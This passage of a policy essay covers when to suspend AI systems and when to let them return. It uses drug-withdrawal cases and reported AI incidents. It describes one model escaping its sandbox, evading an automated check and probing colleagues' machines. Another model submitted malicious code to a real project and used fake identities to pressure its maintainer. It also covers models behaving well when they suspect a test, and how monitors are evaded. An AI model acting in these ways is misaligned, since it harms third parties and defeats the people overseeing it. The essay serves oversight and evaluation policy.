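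If the city can't afford provisional payments, it could grant the service a five-month exemption. Staff would take the hardest claims first, and the service would handle renewals where little had changed. The city would run the income check itself, using tax records. It would let the service approve claims but send every proposed refusal to a person. Each month, an outside auditor would recheck 150 randomly chosen claims that the service had decided, making a fresh decision on each. If the auditor found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 2%.

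The city should tell claimants that an AI service operating under an exemption is handling their claims, how to ask for a person instead, and when the exemption ends. It should also warn other cities that use the service.

**Records.** Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol for withdrawing AI systems. Near the start, the organisation saves the system's outputs, decision logs and data. The city should hold these records itself for as long as anyone might appeal, because the supplier may delete its copies when the contract ends. It should also label every judgement that came from the service. Otherwise, staff who see "high risk" on a family's file may trust it without knowing where it came from.

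**Past decisions.** Stopping a system doesn't undo the harm it has done. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority looked for fraud in childcare benefit claims with an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government resigned in January 2021, but during that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation, according to Frimpong. The city should therefore reopen past cases itself instead of waiting for appeals. It should start with refusals, because a family wrongly refused help is still losing money every month.

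One difficulty with any such protocol, Frimpong points out, is that an organisation has to collect evidence against itself. The paper suggests that regulators or large customers make the protocol compulsory, and that the law give some protection to people who report failures honestly. A city could write the same duties into its contract before it starts using a service.

The deadline will be hardest to keep if hiring goes badly. If staff can decide only 1,400 of the 2,000 monthly claims when the exemption ends, the city should renew it for no more than the remaining 600. Someone outside the benefits department should decide whether to renew it at all, after asking whether neighbouring cities could lend staff.

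### When dependence protects the developer

Exempting essential systems from suspension gives developers a reason to make their systems hard to replace. A developer could make customers' data difficult to export, or offer low prices until its competitors leave the market and customers lay off the staff who used to do the work.

Generic drugs show how dependence can limit a regulator. The FDA has approved more than 250 generics from Sun Pharma since the late 2000s, when the company began to accumulate violations. The FDA later found that it could not ban everything from Sun's factory without risking shortages. Peter Baker, a former FDA inspector, said of such companies, "They grew to be monsters and now we can't go back." Sun may not have sought this dependence as protection, since low prices and easy approvals would have produced it anyway, but an overseer has to deal with dependence whether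 or not anyone planned it.

An overseer shouldn't try to prevent dependence altogether, because people come to rely on anything that works well. Customers who could leave if a better product appeared at the same price probably stay because the system is useful. If they couldn't leave, something other than its benefit is keeping them, and the overseer should not count their reliance in the system's favour.

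The simplest protection is to stop dependence from growing during an exemption. The supplier could keep its existing customers but take no new ones, much as the British regulator barred new patients from Tavneos months before it planned to revoke the authorisation. William Hubbard, a former FDA deputy commissioner, thought the agency should have responded to Sun's violations by refusing to approve more of the company's drugs. Woodcock said the FDA feared that doing so would bring lawsuits. AI customers and regulators can avoid that problem by writing the limit into contracts or licences in advance.

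A contract could also make the supplier pay the transition cost when its own violation causes the stop. The supplier would owe more if its customers found it harder to leave, which would give it a reason not to make them dependent. But small suppliers might not be able to afford insurance against this charge, which would favour the large firms that customers already find hardest to replace. Suppliers would also have more reason to hide violations. A cap based on revenue would ease the burden on small suppliers, and a lower charge for prompt reporting would reduce the incentive to hide violations.

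Customers can do the most before anything goes wrong. For example, a hospital can run one ward without its warning system for a day each month. This keeps nurses in practice and gives the hospital its own estimate of the harm and disruption a stop would cause, which it can compare with the supplier's. The drill carries some risk, so the hospital should add staff that day.

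## Setting the conditions for return

An overseer who suspends a system should write down, on the same day, what would end the suspension. Otherwise, people who miss the system will keep asking for it back, and the overseer will have nothing definite to tell them. They notice the lost benefit every day but can't see any breaches the suspension prevents. The overseer may then tire of arguing and end the suspension, whether or not anyone has repaired the system.

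A suspension can also become permanent through neglect, without anyone deciding to withdraw the system. The engineers who understood it move to other work, and its customers find substitutes.

Conditions don't help if nobody has a reason to meet them. European regulators had said what evidence they would need to lift the suspension of rosiglitazone, but the drug never returned. Its maker probably had little to gain from an expensive trial of an old drug with a bad reputation. Good conditions therefore also specify who will collect the evidence, who will pay for it, and when the suspension will become a withdrawal if the evidence hasn't arrived.

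### Two medicines that came back

Alosetron treats irritable bowel syndrome in women whose main symptom is diarrhoea. The FDA approved it in February 2000. By November the agency had reviewed 70 serious cases, 49 of ischaemic colitis (bowel damage from poor blood flow) and 21 of severe constipation. Some patients had died. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew the drug that month.

Thousands of patients wrote to the FDA and persuaded it to bring alosetron back, many of them saying that nothing else had let them leave the house. The danger had not changed since the drug was withdrawn. Trials suggested that about three in every 1,000 patients would develop ischaemic colitis within six months, and about one in 1,000 would have serious complications of constipation. In June 2002 the FDA let alosetron return, but only for women with severe symptoms who had not improved on other treatments,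 and they started on half the original daily dose. Doctors had to declare that they were qualified to prescribe it, and patients had to sign an agreement about the risks. Patients had to stop taking it at once if they became constipated, and they also had to stop if a trial period at the full dose didn't help them.

Reports collected over the following decade suggest roughly one case of ischaemic colitis for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. This is lower than the rate in the trials, but the two aren't comparable because doctors don't report every case. The restrictions had a clearer effect on who took the risk. A woman with mild symptoms had as much chance of bowel damage as one who was housebound, and much less to gain. In 2016 the FDA dropped most of the paperwork, but the drug's narrow approved use and prominent warning remain.

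New evidence mattered more in the return of natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis. The FDA approved it in November 2004, and its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended it three months later. Two trial patients had developed PML, a brain infection that often kills or disables, and a third case soon emerged. The companies then had doctors re-examine more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials. They found no more cases, so they estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000). A two-year trial had also found that natalizumab cut relapses by about two thirds.

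The FDA let the drug return in June 2006. Every American patient, prescriber and infusion centre had to join a registry. Staff asked about symptoms before each infusion, and doctors reassessed patients after three months, after six, and every six months after that. The registry was still running nearly 20 years later.

The first explanation of the danger was incomplete. Both of the original multiple sclerosis patients had also been taking the drug interferon beta, so the FDA required patients to take natalizumab alone. From 2008, patients taking it alone developed PML too. By early 2012 there had been 212 cases among about 99,600 patients worldwide, or 2.1 per 1,000, which was twice the original estimate but within its range. By then researchers also knew which patients were most at risk. The rate ranged from less than 0.1 per 1,000 in patients without antibodies to the virus that causes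 PML to 11 per 1,000 in those who had antibodies, had been treated for a long time and had previously taken immune suppressants. Restricting the drug had not prevented PML, but following up patients made it possible to steer the most vulnerable towards other treatments.

Both drugs came back, unaltered, because regulators changed who used them and how closely doctors monitored patients. An AI system can return on the same basis. A developer that can't show it has removed the system's tendency to evade safeguards may still be able to show that outside controls are enough for a narrow use.

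### How OpenAI restored its long-task model

OpenAI relied on both fixes and closer monitoring when it restored limited access to the model that had left its sandbox and worked around an automated check. It turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models tended to forget instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. A new monitor reviewed whole sessions, because a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor could pause a session and alert the user, who could let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

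OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged every miss low in severity.

The replays are decent evidence that the new safeguards would have caught most of the old failures, but much weaker evidence about serious failures in general. OpenAI didn't publish the number of replays. If there were 20 independent replays, each with a serious action, and the safeguards caught all 20, they could still be missing up to 14% of such actions, at 95% confidence. OpenAI also noted that the model doesn't always repeat its original behaviour in a replay, so a replay in which nothing goes wrong may only mean that the model didn't try.

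Whether a case is "low severity" also depends on who judges it. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on a shared computing system, but the command timed out. An outside reviewer might have graded that case by what the command was meant to do.

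On 20 July, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since access resumed. The same day, it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The attack happened during testing, not in the limited internal use that the statement covered, but it shows how much a company can miss in its own systems.

Two features of the return deserve more caution than they seem to have received. First, the user who decides whether an alarm is false also wants the work finished. Second, OpenAI has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often. That is reasonable, since people learn to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms, but each adjustment changes the safeguard that justified the return. OpenAI should repeat the replays after each adjustment.

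### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

An outside body has tested a misbehaving model much more thoroughly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that evaluates AI models, had its own incident in July 2026 while running a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

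In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. After trying permitted methods, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. An outside developer safely examined some of the model's code and warned the maintainers, who refused the change. AISI noticed on 28 July, about three days after the activity began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It ended all the runs within an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm. The faulty instructions were only part of the cause, since agents also overstepped in some runs where the task was solvable as intended.

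AISI then suspended its own highest-risk cyber tests and named three changes it would make before resuming: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and better test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made all three by 1 October and could resume most of its testing. This is a good example of a suspension with a stated end, but AISI both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them, with some help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The conditions would also have been stronger if they had required results, such as staff trying to reach the internet in 50 ways and failing, because people can disagree about whether control is "tighter".

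### What the replays found

In October AISI and Anthropic separately published replays of the attack on the software project. Both used simulated responses, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replays in which the researchers restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of these replays, even with all 16 pieces added. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

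Anthropic's replays suggest that a correction works better before an attack than during one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), the model began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in 13% once Anthropic had edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In replays that began partway through the attack, the model stopped unprompted 2% of the time, and a similar edit raised that to 5%. Anthropic was assessing its own model in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), but its results fit AISI's. A repair that works at the start of a task may fail halfway through a breach, so testers should begin some trials mid-breach. A monitor should also be able to stop the system, because a warning may have no effect.

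Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios to measure how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside its task.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
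| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. Newer models also began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time in Anthropic's own replays, although they were continuing another model's work, which may have seemed odd to them. OpenAI's models became worse with each release, so replacing a model with its successor does not by itself fix the problem. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its reasoning described its results as fabricated in 89% of runs.

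A score of zero can also reflect a lack of skill. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might have gone ahead.

### Why a clean retest proves less than it seems to

The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing them. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may explain the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised the test.

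Suppose a model attacks in half of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 98% of tests, testers will see it attack in only 1% of runs. A properly repaired model that attacks in 1% of all tasks would get the same score, but in real use the unrepaired one would attack 50 times as often.

Testers could count only the runs in which the model didn't suspect a test, but they can't reliably identify those runs. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that answer 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the model may also have had suspicions that it didn't write down.

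Results also depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in one of AISI's 300 runs. In Anthropic's simulations, the same model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The two organisations used different scenarios and counted different things, so neither figure is wrong. But an overseer who saw only AISI's figure could have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

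A bad test result is more informative than a good one. A model that attacks even when it suspects a test has clearly not been repaired. Good behavior may only mean that the model suspected the test, so it still needs to be monitored in real work, under limits that would contain a failure.

### Six conditions

These cases suggest six conditions for return. The table applies them to the hospital whose warning system switched off its own audit log.

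| Condition | What the hospital could require |
|---|---|
| The cause is known | Engineers can make a copy of the system switch off its log, and can predict when it won't |
| The repair works on old and new cases | The log stays on in the original circumstances and in others the developer hasn't seen |
| Someone without a stake has checked | The hospital chooses the tester, and the developer can't veto the report |
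| Independent monitoring is back | The log is on a machine the system can't reach, and an alarm sounds when staff cut it off on purpose |
| Access returns in stages | A senior nurse screens every alert for a month, then one ward uses the system, then the others |
| Something will trigger another stop | Any gap in the log stops the system, and so do too many errors in a weekly check |

Natalizumab is a warning about the first condition. The explanation that the side effect occurred in combination with interferon fitted every multiple sclerosis case known in 2005, but it was incomplete. An explanation is more convincing if it has made a correct prediction, for example that the fault would appear in a setting nobody had tried before. If the cause remains uncertain, the later conditions have to be stricter.

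Testing on new cases matters because a developer can fit a repair to the incidents it knows about. OpenAI's repairs before the Hugging Face attack, for example, held for less than two days. The tester should write some of the new cases and keep them from the developer, or they will end up in the system's training data.

Outside investigators can also have a stake in the findings. AISI's choices helped cause its incident, and it is sharing the records with METR for outside review. Independent testing also depends on access. Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release. An overseer should therefore make access for a named tester a condition of return, rather than rely on the developer to agree.

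The restored monitoring should check the system's actions as well as its written reasoning. Mythos 5's reasoning often included bad arguments that its target was simulated, all of which favoured carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the breach because the model's faulty reasoning made it look acceptable. Anthropic says the filters on the public version of the model would have flagged AISI's incident immediately, but AISI had turned them off. The overseer should therefore test the system both with and without the safeguards it will have in use, to learn how much difference they make.

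Restoring access in stages limits the damage if a system meets the earlier conditions but is still unsafe. Access to Fable 5 and its sister model returned this way, though Perez notes that AI laws almost entirely neglect this kind of reopening. Each stage needs its own pass mark, or access will widen simply because time has passed.

A trigger should be strict enough to catch a relapse without stopping a healthy system every month. Suppose the hospital compares 200 log entries a week with patients' charts, and about 1% of entries contain innocent mistakes, or two a week on average. If the hospital stops the system at seven or more errors in a week, innocent mistakes alone will trigger a stop about once every four years. If the error rate rises to 5%, the check will catch it in the first week nearly nine times in ten. A single confirmed case of tampering, however, should be enough to stop the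 system.

The hospital should also copy the rule that alosetron patients had to stop taking the drug if it wasn't helping. If a system returns under expensive supervision and shows no independent benefit after a fair trial, the hospital should stop using it.

Meeting these conditions could take months, and a developer may reasonably complain that no new system faces such demands. For a minor breach, the overseer can scale down every condition. One engineer might find the cause in a day, a colleague from another department might check the repair, and the stages of the return might last a week. Whether the breach is minor or serious, the developer should get the list of conditions at the start, and the overseer shouldn't add to it later unless the investigation finds something new.

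### Whether a retrained model is the same system

Developers often repair a model by training it further, after which the old evidence may no longer apply. When the retrained model is judged, a developer would like to count the old model's benefits but not its violations, while a critic might want to count only the violations.

An overseer can't tell from the name or version number whether a system is new, and should ask what changed and which evidence the change affects. If the developer only added a filter, the underlying model has the same tendency to evade. If the developer trained the model further, some of the old behaviour may survive in situations that the new training didn't cover, as Dubiński and colleagues found with models that passed standard tests. A model trained from scratch on different data is more plausibly new, but if the developer kept the tasks that rewarded cheating,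 the fault may come back.

When a model is retrained, the old version's months of safe operation count for less, but the violation should stay on the model's record until the developer shows that the cause is gone. This is harsher on the developer than discounting both kinds of evidence equally, but the developer knows what it changed and can test the effects more easily than anyone else.

Evidence of benefit can carry over to a new version of a system with a smaller test, as it does from an original medicine to a generic copy. A hospital could run both versions of its warning system on 10,000 past patients. If the versions disagreed about 300 of them, doctors could review those charts instead of repeating the whole study. This comparison wouldn't show whether the new version evades oversight, so the hospital would still need the other tests.

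### Whether a system that evaded oversight should return at all

There is a serious case for never bringing such a system back. It may recognise the tests meant to clear it, and an unrepaired system would also behave well while watched. If a substitute exists, restoring it exposes the overseer to risk for little gain. OpenAI drew that conclusion about the model that escaped in September and decided to start a new model instead of resuming training.

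If an overseer permanently bans a model, its replacement may be no better. Six of the eight models in AISI's scenarios tried at least once to attack someone outside their task, and practical obstacles may have held back a seventh. An overseer who banned them all would have few capable models left. Some of those might have undiscovered faults, whereas investigators have studied Mythos 5 for months and know a good deal about when it goes wrong. Permanent bans would also give developers another reason to hide evasions.

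Whether a suspended system can return probably depends on how much the intended use relies on its good conduct. If outside controls can prevent serious harm even when the system misbehaves, it can return to that use after meeting the six conditions. Some uses, however, need wide permissions that nobody can police from outside. A system that deliberately deceived people, or evaded oversight again after a serious repair, should not get those permissions back, because the overseer would need to know that its disposition had changed, and current tests can't establish that.

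OpenAI could reasonably let its long-task model work on mathematics on a computer with no outside connection, and check the results with a proof checker on another machine. Giving the model access to live code and colleagues' machines would require much better evidence than a small set of replays that OpenAI graded itself.
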